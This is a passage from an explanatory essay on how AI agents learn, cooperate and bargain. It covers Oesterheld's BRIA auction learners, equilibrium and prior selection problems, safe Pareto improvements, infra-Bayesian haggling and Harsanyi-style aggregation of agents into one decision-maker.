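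The promises matter because comparing average rewards can mislead. Suppose an agent picks a number from a list each day and receives it as a reward. If the agent tests "take the largest" mainly on days when all the numbers are small, and tests a worse rule on days when they are large, the worse rule will have the higher average. A hypothesis that recommends the largest number and promises exactly that reward will keep its promise whichever days the agent tests it on.

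### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA can be computed by constructing one from an auction. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at 0, and in each round the agent does the following:

1. It takes a bid from each hypothesis, equal to the hypothesis's promise or the balance of its account, whichever is lower.
2. It follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
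3. It subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward.
4. It pays every hypothesis a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) in round t to the ith hypothesis on the list.

A hypothesis that promises more than it delivers loses money and can no longer bid high, while one that keeps its promises at least breaks even. The allowance gives every hypothesis further chances, since a good one may have been unlucky early on. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero.

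No account ever falls below 0, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards in total by no more than the allowances paid out. With the allowance above, these come to about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most about 0.012 per round on average. Coverage also follows, because a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have been short of money. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it can stay short only by losing more and more on tests.

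In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, suppose one hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 1/2, while another recommends the risky option and promises 1. Whenever the risky hypothesis wins, the agent takes the risky option and gets 0, so the hypothesis loses its whole bid. It can win again only after saving more than 1/2 from its allowance. If it is second on the list, the round number grows about 7.4-fold between wins, so after a loss in round 100 it next wins around round 740 and then around round 5,500. The safe hypothesis breaks even each time it wins. The agent therefore takes the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the contradiction never arises.

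Betting on distant digits of π works in a similar way. In round t, the agent can take a known sum xₜ between 0 and 1, or a payoff equal to the binary digit of π at position 2^t. We assume the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance.

A hypothesis that recommends the known sum and promises xₜ always delivers the promised reward, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns about 0.01 more than promised per test on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must match the larger of xₜ and 1/2. To achieve this, it must choose the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known sum when xₜ is above 1/2. It may choose differently at the start, but such exceptions must become rare.

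### Guarantees and costs

The arguments in both examples generalise. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a BRIA can efficiently identify, in each round, an option guaranteed to pay at least Lₜ, then its average reward will be at least the average of Lₜ in the limit. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that has a safe way to decline. The reward guarantee also extends to options whose payoffs are random or too hard for the agent to predict, as long as the agent can compute their mean.

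A BRIA also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the hypothesis that recommends one box correctly predicts a high reward. BRIAs differ in this from learners that minimise *regret*, the difference between what they earned and what some fixed alternative would have earned. In one version of the problem, an agent takes the first option with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first earns 3/4, while one that always takes the second earns 1/4. But expected regret is p²/4, which is lowest when the agent always takes the second, because the two options then pay the same. A regret minimiser would therefore always take the second option and earn half a point less per round than if it always took the first.

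The auction adds little computation to that of running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis needs on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent needs the extra factor because otherwise one of the hypotheses could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and promise 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Oesterheld explained that a logical inductor is much slower because it has to search for prices that balance its traders' orders, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid.

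Testing hypotheses can reduce a BRIA's reward, because it has to act on a hypothesis to test it and so will occasionally follow one that has always done badly. A logical inductor can instead give an unproven trader a tiny stake that barely affects the market.

### Cooperation without concern for the future

When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, each treats every round as a new decision problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. For any joint distribution over actions that gives each player more than its maximin payoff, meaning the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will play with frequencies arbitrarily close to that distribution. Conversely, any two BRIAs with a modest range of hypotheses get at least their maximin payoffs in the limit.

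The proof works by coordinating the tests. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, suppose two BRIAs share a random signal and always estimate a reward of 1.5:

- In 90 per cent of rounds, both cooperate and neither tests anything.
- In 5 per cent, Row tests hypotheses, cooperating in half of these rounds and defecting in the other half, while Column defects.
- In the last 5 per cent, they swap roles.

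Each player averages 1.925, so neither overestimates. Row tests a hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 3 from defecting only when Column is also defecting, so Row gets 1 and the hypothesis's record falls by 2 each time. Any hypothesis that predicts more than 1.5 overestimates the payoff by at least half a point per test. Row can therefore keep rejecting all of these hypotheses, and both players satisfy the criterion while cooperating in nine rounds out of ten. With fewer test rounds, they can get as close to constant cooperation as they like.

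In the folk theorem for repeated games, a patient player cooperates because defecting now would bring punishment later. A BRIA gives no weight to later rounds, so the threat of later punishment cannot influence it. It cooperates because it got low rewards in the rounds when it tried defecting. Regret minimisers, by contrast, always learn to defect in this game.

The theorem also permits very uneven outcomes. In matching pennies, a player who must always show the same side has a maximin payoff of 0, rather than the 1/2 it could secure by randomising. Two BRIAs could settle on a pattern in which Alice wins nine rounds out of ten. The criterion gives no way to choose among these outcomes.

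### Whether BRIAs would learn to cooperate

The theorem shows only that some BRIAs cooperate, and its proof uses BRIAs designed to cooperate. If Row tested defection at times unrelated to Column's behaviour, Column would cooperate in 92.5 per cent of those rounds. Defecting would then earn Row 2.85 on average, so Row could no longer reject the hypothesis that defecting earns at least 2.5.

Exact copies learn to cooperate without a designed schedule. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld pointed out that when a hypothesis recommending defection wins one copy's auction, it also wins the other's. It therefore earns 1, while hypotheses recommending cooperation earn 2. This no longer holds if hypotheses can make the two agents act differently, for instance by basing their recommendation on the colour of a pixel that only one agent sees. Under some such assumptions, the agents converge to a Nash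 equilibrium instead.

Oesterheld's own experiments generally ended in defection, though the hypotheses were simple and were not designed to coordinate across the two agents. He suggested that designers could let hypotheses request tests at matching times in the two agents, but he was unsure whether cooperation could arise without such fine-tuning.

Later work on simpler learners also suggests that independent experiments threaten cooperation. A *Q-learner* estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It then adjusts that estimate towards the reward it received plus a discounted estimate of future rewards. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies pairs of Q-learners that do not remember past moves, so neither can punish the other. Its results cover a class of competitive games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma.

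Mutual cooperation can last forever if the learners never explore, but if they keep trying other actions with a small probability, they eventually defect almost all the time. The time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor, so someone who stops an experiment early could mistake temporary cooperation for a stable outcome. Xu and Zhao also show that, even without exploration, cooperation cannot last if the learners update their estimates for actions they did not take, which BRIAs never do.

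Q-learners trained together can do better. The 2023 paper *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that cooperation can emerge when a learner trains against itself, which is closer to Oesterheld's case of exact copies.

### Slow learning and short horizons

All the guarantees for BRIAs hold only in the limit. An agent learns faster when good hypotheses soon receive enough money to win and bad ones receive little. The allowance of 1/(t × i²) makes good hypotheses wait extremely long. If a mediocre hypothesis keeps bidding 0.4, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need more than 10^17 rounds to save the 0.4 it needs for its first win, even if it could earn 0.9. A more generous allowance would shorten the wait, but the agent would then spend more rounds following bad advice.

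A myopic agent will also take a high reward now even if it has learned that doing so leads to low rewards for the next thousand rounds. If a task has separate episodes, the agent can avoid this by choosing a plan for each whole episode as a single decision. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could bid on the discounted sum of future rewards, which the agent would pay out as they arrived. But a hypothesis with a good 100-step plan cannot count on winning all 100 auctions. The agent may test a bad hypothesis halfway through and ruin the plan, so the good one has to bid less from the start.

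Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents predict their own actions, take the opposite approach. They argue that learning from what worked in the past is unreliable when other agents are also learning, and that agents should plan using predictions of how the others will change. A BRIA's hypotheses may contain such predictions, but the BRIA judges them only by their past performance. The self-predicting agents can plan ahead, but their guarantees depend on the grain-of-truth condition.

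## Selecting one equilibrium among many

Most of the theorems so far leave many outcomes possible. Patient players, programs that read each other's code, and pairs of BRIAs can all settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. Agents with a reflective oracle play whichever equilibrium their shared oracle determines. The *equilibrium selection problem* is that players may aim at different equilibria.

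### Two teams and two equilibria

Suppose two companies train agents to hand over goods at either a northern or a southern depot. If two agents pick the same depot, the one based closer to it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they pick different depots, both get nothing. Each company trains its agents against one another. The first company's agents end up always going north, and the second's end up always going south. Within each company, the agents earn 2.5 on average and pass every test.

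When agents from the two companies meet, they go to different depots and both get 0. If each tossed a coin to choose a depot, they would pick the same one half the time and earn 1.25 each on average. Each agent plays a best response to the opponents it trained with, so neither company could have found the problem by testing its own agents.

The threat of punishment can make such a mismatch permanent. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one agent expects both players to cooperate in every round. The other expects a cycle in which both cooperate twice and then it alone defects. Each will defect forever if the other departs from the pattern it expects. In round 3 the second agent defects as planned. The first treats this as a violation and starts punishing, and the second soon punishes the first in return. Both then get 1 per round. If the first agent had gone along with the second's pattern,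 it would have averaged 4/3 per round and the second agent 7/3.

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, described this problem for a world in which several developers deploy powerful AI systems. Clifton treats each developer's choice of learning algorithm as a move in a game. Even if the developers agree on how to measure the common good, several combinations of agents may achieve it equally well, and agents from different combinations may clash. An agent's safety therefore depends partly on how other developers design their agents.

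### Threats and mismatched priors

Agents can also clash because they are wrong about each other's beliefs. In an example adapted from Clifton, one agent demands something worth 2 from another and threatens an attack in which the target would lose 10 and the threatener 5. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself to attacking. If the target thinks the probability of this is q, it expects to lose 10q by refusing and 2 by giving in, so it gives in when q is above 0.2.

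Suppose the threatener believes the target puts q at 0.4. It expects the target to give in, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But the target actually puts q at 0.1, expects to lose only 1 by refusing, and refuses. The attack goes ahead, although each agent made the best choice given its beliefs. If they had shared either value of q, there would have been no attack, because at 0.4 the target would have given in, and at 0.1 the threatener would have known the threat was useless.

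Clifton calls this the *prior selection problem*. Game theorists usually avoid it by assuming a common prior, as Aumann did. But an agent with limited computing power may have many reasonable priors to choose from, and it can learn little about another agent's private information by observation. Clifton therefore suggests that developers coordinate in advance. They could build a single agent together, agree on a compatible set of agents, or at least agree on a procedure for the most dangerous encounters. Such a procedure might turn publicly observed data into a shared probability. If it averaged the agents' reported beliefs instead, the target would gain by understating q.

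One reader replied that both problems are cases of not knowing enough about the other player, and preferred to address this lack of knowledge directly. Clifton answered that developers, unlike strangers who meet by chance, can arrange for their agents to know the relevant facts about each other.

### Bargaining solutions as focal points

A *focal point* is an option that stands out, so that people expect each other to choose it. If two people must each write down a division of 100 dollars and get paid only if their answers match, both will probably write 50–50. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome from those the players could reach, given what they would get without an agreement. If all developers built agents that used the same rule, the outcome it picks would be a focal point.

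However, several rules are reasonable. Suppose two agents share a machine and get nothing unless they agree how to use it. Spending all the machine's time on project A would give the first agent 4 and the second 1. Spending it all on project B would give them 1 and 2.

| Rule | Share of time on A | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Largest product of gains (Nash's solution) | 5/6 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
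| Largest total | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the first agent insists on the largest total and the second on equal payoffs, both get nothing. Those two rules also require a common scale for the agents' utilities, which expected-utility theory does not provide.

Players may also reject a deal because they disagree about what would happen without it. In a game of chicken, if each player expects to dare while the other yields, neither would want to toss a coin to decide who dares. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players also have a reason to feign this confidence to get a better deal.

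### Safe Pareto improvements

A change to a game is a *safe Pareto improvement* if every player is certain to do at least as well as it would have in the original game. The players therefore don't need to agree on how the original game would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament appoints a representative whose strategic judgement it trusts more than its own.

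Each representative chooses whether to arm and whether to demand the desert or yield it. If an armed country meets an unarmed one, the armed country gains 5 and the other loses 5. Arming is therefore always better, and both representatives arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each country loses 3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. When neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same, except that if both demand the desert, they have a harmless dispute and each gets 1.

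The parliaments can improve on this by jointly telling their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a harmless dispute as if each country lost 3 from it. They could enforce the second instruction through the representatives' pay. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain the same way.

| What the representatives do | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the new instructions |
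|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The size of the gain depends on how the representatives bargain. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands with probability 1/4, so the chance of war is 1/16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both representatives were certain to demand, each country's payoff would rise from −3 to 1. The parliaments can accept the change without knowing which case is closer to how their representatives would bargain.

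The argument assumes that players never choose strictly dominated actions, and that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The instructions must also be conditional, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs can make them conditional. Each program plays the improved game if the other does the same, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. More generally, players can achieve any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium, as long as the original play gives each player at least its reservation value.

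### Commitments that others can verify

A country can see whether its rival has brought an army, but not whether the rival's representative treats a harmless dispute as a war. A representative who secretly used the true payoffs would always demand the desert, because demanding is dominant under those payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do.

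In one example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by announcing it or by sending its navy. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but that is strictly dominated. If both make the larger claim and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, for a total of 7, the highest available. If each country expects to get nearly 5 by sending its navy while the other backs down, no single agreement can satisfy both, because their expectations add up to more than 7.

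Instead of acting directly, the countries can play a *token game*. They first agree on a lottery over real actions for each combination of the words "announcement" and "navy". Each country then secretly writes one of the words on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and the lottery for that combination determines what they do. The lotteries turn every original payoff v into an expected payoff of 0.6v + 2.

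| Choices | Original payoffs | Token-game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

For example, the payoffs of 5 and 2 come from a lottery with a 2/3 chance of (8, −1) and a 1/3 chance of (−1, 8). (The paper prints −5.5 for the last case, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even lottery between 2 and −10.) The players care about the real payoffs throughout, so nobody has to pretend otherwise. If they use public random numbers, anyone can check that they took the right actions.

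Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this method cannot improve a two-player game if two different payoff pairs that could result from the original play are Pareto-optimal. The conversion would have to leave both pairs unchanged, and a straight-line formula that leaves two values unchanged leaves all values unchanged. The desert dispute is such a game, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both Pareto-optimal.

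For token games that use lotteries, a computer can quickly decide whether an improvement exists. Deciding this for promises not to take certain actions is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. If all players can credibly reveal how they would have played, they can find an improvement whenever the original play could lead to an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

The 2026 paper also lets the players pay each other, which made improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If they can also sell an outsider a contract tied to the token game's result, an improvement exists in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

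### Whether players would accept an improvement

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, warns in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements that players may not accept them. If war becomes harmless, a player may demand more than it otherwise would, so the other player will take part only if it can verify that the first has not raised its demands. Players may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the selection problem.

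*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each player prefers to take part in renegotiation. The players' programs first work out what their original programs would do, then renegotiate if the result is inefficient. No player ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the proof assumes simultaneous commitments and players who can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. It also worries that AI systems might commit too early. For example, two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before seeing that the other had done the same, which might leave no room for an improvement.

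### Hypotheses that leave something open

Safe Pareto improvements take the players' way of bargaining as given. Vanessa Kosoy studies whether agents could reach good outcomes just by learning well. She uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe part of an environment and leave the rest unspecified.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution over everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis h is a set of distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. The value of the hypothesis is

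V(h) = max over policies π of [min over distributions P in h of E_P(u | π)].

Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Alice's hypothesis is that Bob cooperates in every even round. The hypothesis leaves his odd rounds unspecified. Her best policy is to defect throughout, which gets her 3 in even rounds and at least 1 in odd rounds, so the hypothesis guarantees her an average of 2 per round. The hypothesis remains true however complicated Bob's behaviour in odd rounds is. A Bayesian would need a hypothesis that also described the odd rounds correctly.

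*fixed points in mortal population games*, a post from Kosoy's research stream, compares such hypotheses to physical laws. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling object without predicting the weather. Agents that use these hypotheses may avoid the grain-of-truth problem because they don't need a complete description of an opponent as complex as themselves. But a hypothesis that leaves too much open is of little use. If Alice's hypothesis allows Bob to do anything, she can count only on her maximin payoff, which she could secure without learning anything about him.

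So far, the theory is more developed for single agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the advantage named in its title. For several agents, the main proposal is still informal.

### How infra-Bayesian agents haggle

The forum post *infra bayesian haggling* develops an idea of Kosoy's about agents that repeat a game indefinitely. Each agent knows its own payoffs and starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the others. The agents may have different hypotheses and different priors. Each follows the same procedure:

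1. It finds the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen.
2. It keeps those with the highest value.
3. It draws one of these at random, using its prior.
4. It works out the best policy under that hypothesis.
5. It follows this policy until something happens that the hypothesis rules out, then returns to step 1.

The agent is optimistic in choosing among hypotheses but pessimistic about whatever its chosen hypothesis leaves open. The value of that hypothesis is the agent's *demand*. The agent abandons hypotheses and never adds any, so its demand can only stay the same or fall, which makes the process resemble haggling.

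The post considers simple hypotheses, each with a finite number of states. For each state, a hypothesis lists the moves the others might make in response to each of the agent's actions. "Bob plays tit-for-tat" is one such hypothesis. Every agent also has the hypothesis that anything may happen, which no experience can refute. The post excludes hypotheses with irreversible consequences, such as an opponent that defects forever after a single defection, because an agent could ruin its prospects under such a hypothesis while testing a different one.

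In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start with the hypothesis that they can defect while the other cooperates. Each demands 3, both defect, and both hypotheses fail. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses. The result depends on how fast their demands fall:

| How demands fall | Likely result |
|---|---|
| At similar rates | Both demand about 2 and cooperate |
| Slightly faster for the first agent | They usually cooperate, but sometimes only the second defects |
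| Much faster for the first agent | The first demands only 1, and both probably defect forever |

In the last case, the first agent could also get 1 while the second gets 2.5. According to the post, mutual defection is more likely because the hypothesis that anything may happen is simple and impossible to refute. An agent that adopts it always defects, so every hypothesis under which the other agent is guaranteed more than 1 eventually fails.

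### Passwords and stable cycles

Compatible demands are not enough for cooperation, because the agents must also start cooperating at the same time. The post suggests that this could happen through *password hypotheses*. For example, Alice's hypothesis might be that if she plays the password "cooperate, defect, defect", Bob will then cooperate for as long as she does. The hypothesis doesn't restrict what Bob does while she plays the password.

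Suppose Bob has a similar hypothesis with the password "defect, cooperate, cooperate". Both agents finish their passwords in round 3 and cooperate in round 4. Each sees the other cooperate, as it expected, so both keep cooperating. Neither password influenced the other agent, but neither agent sees evidence against its belief that its own password worked. If Bob's password had included a fourth move, "defect", Alice would have seen him defect in round 4 and tried another hypothesis.

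The post argues that agents are likely to finish at the same time before they run out of passwords. There are 2ⁿ passwords of length n, while the number of ways two agents' timings can differ grows only as n². If each agent's hypotheses have up to 20 states and passwords make up half its prior, the post's estimate gives about 1,600 combinations of timings, compared with roughly a million passwords of length 20.

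Each agent has finitely many hypotheses, so it eventually stops changing them. The agents then repeat the same sequence of moves, which the post calls a *stable cycle*. If their priors favour simple hypotheses, simple cycles are more likely, so the agents may tend towards focal points.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The post proves two propositions about a single learner. The first is that if the environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, a sufficiently patient agent gets nearly the value of that hypothesis or more. A true hypothesis always remains available, so the agent never follows one with a lower value. When the agent follows a false hypothesis, it either gets the value of that hypothesis or falls short, and together these failures reduce a patient agent's value very little. The second extends this result to all hypotheses of the post's simple type by using larger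 sets of hypotheses for more patient agents.

Neither proposition shows that two such learners will cooperate. The post conjectures that they will find the Pareto-optimal outcome if there is only one and they have enough passwords of varied lengths. For two-player games in general, it conjectures that the stable cycle will either be close to Pareto-optimal or give one agent only the payoff of its cautious, worst-case strategy while the other best-responds. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of the second case.

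The argument has several gaps. By the time demands become compatible, the agents may already have used up the passwords they need. If they have agreed on a cycle of several moves, they must also start it at the same point. The hypotheses exclude chance, so an opponent that defects at random 1 per cent of the time fits only hypotheses that leave its moves open. Kosoy, who guided the work, considers it potentially important but acknowledges that there is not yet even a rigorous conjecture.

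*Learning to Forgive* (Norman, 2006) proves a related idea for a different kind of learner. Its players adopt hypotheses about each other and test them statistically. If they choose hypotheses conservatively enough, they spend almost all their time close to efficient equilibria whose strategies are forgiving.

With three or more players, haggling can fail even in theory. In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They receive what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, everyone gets nothing. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at similar rates, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there. The result is (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

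### Five possible worlds

Kosoy has described five ways the search for a theory of many agents could turn out, modelled on a list of five possible worlds in complexity theory.

| World | Theory | Cooperation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihiland | There is no coherent theory even of one agent | No theory supports it | The problem may not be well defined |
| Discordia | There is a theory of one agent but not of many | Conflict is probably common, even among highly sophisticated agents | There is no principled way to serve several users |
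| Linguistica | Agents fall into types, and strong guarantees hold only within a type | Agents cooperate mainly with their own type | An AI system must know or learn the human type |
| Economica | One theory covers all agents, but it needs principles that only make sense for groups | Strong cooperation could be widespread | Researchers probably have to work out the theory of many agents |
| Harmonia | One theory covers all agents and follows from principles for a single agent | Sufficiently rational agents get strong guarantees automatically | The theory still helps with serving several users and with uncertainty about their values |

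Reflective oracles suggest Linguistica, because agents that use different oracles are not guaranteed to predict one another. Haggling could fit Economica or Harmonia. It fits Economica if researchers have to add good outcomes as a separate requirement on learning algorithms, and Harmonia if good outcomes follow from requirements that make sense for a single learner.

Kosoy considers Nihiland and Discordia quite unlikely and the other three plausible, but gives no numerical probabilities. However, she says researchers understand interacting agents much less well than single agents.

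The case for Discordia is stronger than her estimate suggests. Each proposal so far replaces one selection problem with another. Bargaining solutions require agreement on a rule, and safe Pareto improvements require agreement on which improvement to use. In haggling, the agent that lowers its demands more slowly gets the better deal, so each developer has a reason to give its agent more ambitious hypotheses. Choosing a prior then becomes a bargaining game between developers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem".

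On the other hand, few people have worked on the subject, so their failure to find a general theory is only weak evidence that none exists. With safe Pareto improvements, players can also sometimes avoid the worst outcomes without agreeing on an equilibrium. If Discordia is the actual world, making agents more intelligent will not make them cooperate reliably, and developers will have to agree in advance on how their agents should deal with one another.

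## Combining several agents into one decision-maker

Agents that might not settle on the same equilibrium can also let one decision-maker act for all of them. For example, a couple may buy a household robot together, or two countries may build one AI system instead of two competing ones. The agents then have to decide what the shared decision-maker should do when their wishes conflict.

### Harsanyi's theorem

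The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

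apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights has to be negative.

An example shows why the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice's plan gives her a utility of 4 and Bob 0, Bob's plan gives Alice 0 and him 4, and a compromise gives both 2. If a coin toss decides whose plan they follow, each has an expected utility of 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and the compromise, and the group must be too. Because the group maximises expected utility, it values the toss at the average of its values for the two plans, so it must value the compromise at that average as well. The same argument applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum meets all the resulting conditions.

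The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Alice's utilities double and her weight halves, the group makes the same decisions as before, so the weights mean nothing until the members agree on a common scale. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) lists the need to compare members' utilities as a drawback of the sum, along with its bias towards small groups with strong opinions. For example, if two members would each gain 1 from a plan and a third would gain 5 from the alternative, an unweighted sum favours the alternative.

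Philosophers also disagree about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the standard objection is that the utility numbers may have no connection to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) respond by imagining a utilitarian observer who adds up people's well-being and whose judgements about lotteries meet Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that her measures of well-being must then be expected-utility representations of people's preferences. The objection matters less for a jointly owned machine, because its owners want it to satisfy their preferences.

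### Dividing a cake

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, used a cake to argue that the weighted sum is too rigid. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If Alice gets a share x and her weight is w, the joint agent maximises

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

When w is above 1/2, this increases with x, so Alice gets the whole cake even if her weight is only 0.51. When w is below 1/2, Bob gets it all. When w is exactly 1/2, every division has the same value, so a tiny bribe could decide who gets what. Alice and Bob might want to toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. The joint agent would therefore have no reason to toss the coin, and if it did, whoever lost would have a reason to ignore the result.

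Maximising the product of their utilities gives a more appealing answer. The product x(1 − x) is 1/4 when they share the cake equally and 0 when one of them gets it all. If neither gets anything without an agreement, this is Nash's bargaining solution. With unequal weights, the joint agent maximises

x^w × (1 − x)^(1 − w),

which is highest when x = w, so a weight of 0.6 gives Alice 60 per cent of the cake. The members also don't need a common scale, because multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every division.

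Ignoring scale can be wasteful, however. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens that are worth 1 dollar each to Alice and 3 dollars each to Bob. The product rule gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 dollars to Alice and 150 to Bob. If Bob instead took all the tokens and paid Alice 100 dollars, he would have a net gain of 200 dollars, and both would be better off. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* therefore argues that a model of bargaining should let the agents pay each other.

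### Fairness and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant has developed the product rule into a theory called *geometric rationality*, named after the geometric mean. If Alice and Bob both want an indivisible hat, the rule can rank a coin toss strictly above giving the hat to either of them. This ranking violates the independence axiom, which Garrabrant rejects.

His example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. The following utilities fit the story:

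| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The product is 3 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston, so without the job they would choose Boston. Suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of the job, and they will move to California if he gets it. If their fallback is Boston, Alice expects 2 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 17.6. If it is Atlanta, she expects 2.2 and he 8.2, for a product of 18.04. They therefore plan to move to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job. This violates the independence axiom, because both plans include the same chance of California and the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta.

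A standard objection is that others can exploit such preferences. When the job falls through, somebody could offer to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they compared the two cities afresh, they would pay to undo their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because Bob accepted Atlanta in exchange for a large chance of California. They are updateless, since they keep to the policy that was best before they learned about the job. Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat different kinds of preference in this way.

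One critic responded that "Atlanta after losing the Californian job" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job". If the couple can value these outcomes differently, they satisfy the axiom. But the axiom forbids very little if people can redescribe outcomes whenever they seem to violate it. Another critic suggested that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant answered that he had chosen such a large decision as his example because adequate compensation might not be possible.

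### Diminishing returns and agreements made in advance

*Total utilitarianism is fine* defends the weighted sum by arguing that the cake example is misleading, because people usually get less out of each additional slice. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their shares, equal weights give each of them half the cake, and a weight of 0.6 on Alice's utility gives her about 69 per cent. The joint agent then compromises without a special rule for fairness.

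If their utilities are linear, Alice is just as happy with a 50% chance of the whole cake as with half of it for certain. The post argues that a joint agent that always splits the cake is then more risk-averse than either person it serves. If they care about fairness itself, their utility functions should already include it.

Another defence relies on agreements made before the members know who will benefit. Suppose the joint agent's budget can buy 14 cakes for whoever lives near the bakery or 10 for whoever lives far away, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one who lives nearby. If the agent splits the budget equally, each gets either 7 or 5 cakes, an average of 6. If it spends everything on the person who lives nearby, each gets either 14 or none, an average of 7. If their utilities are linear in cakes, Alice and Bob should therefore both prefer the second deal, even though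 it will leave one of them with nothing.

Wei Dai described a starker case. One AI system wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60 per cent into staples. A merged system that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. But they could toss a coin they both trusted and then build a machine that pursued the winner's goal. Each would have about an even chance of success, and the resulting machine would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

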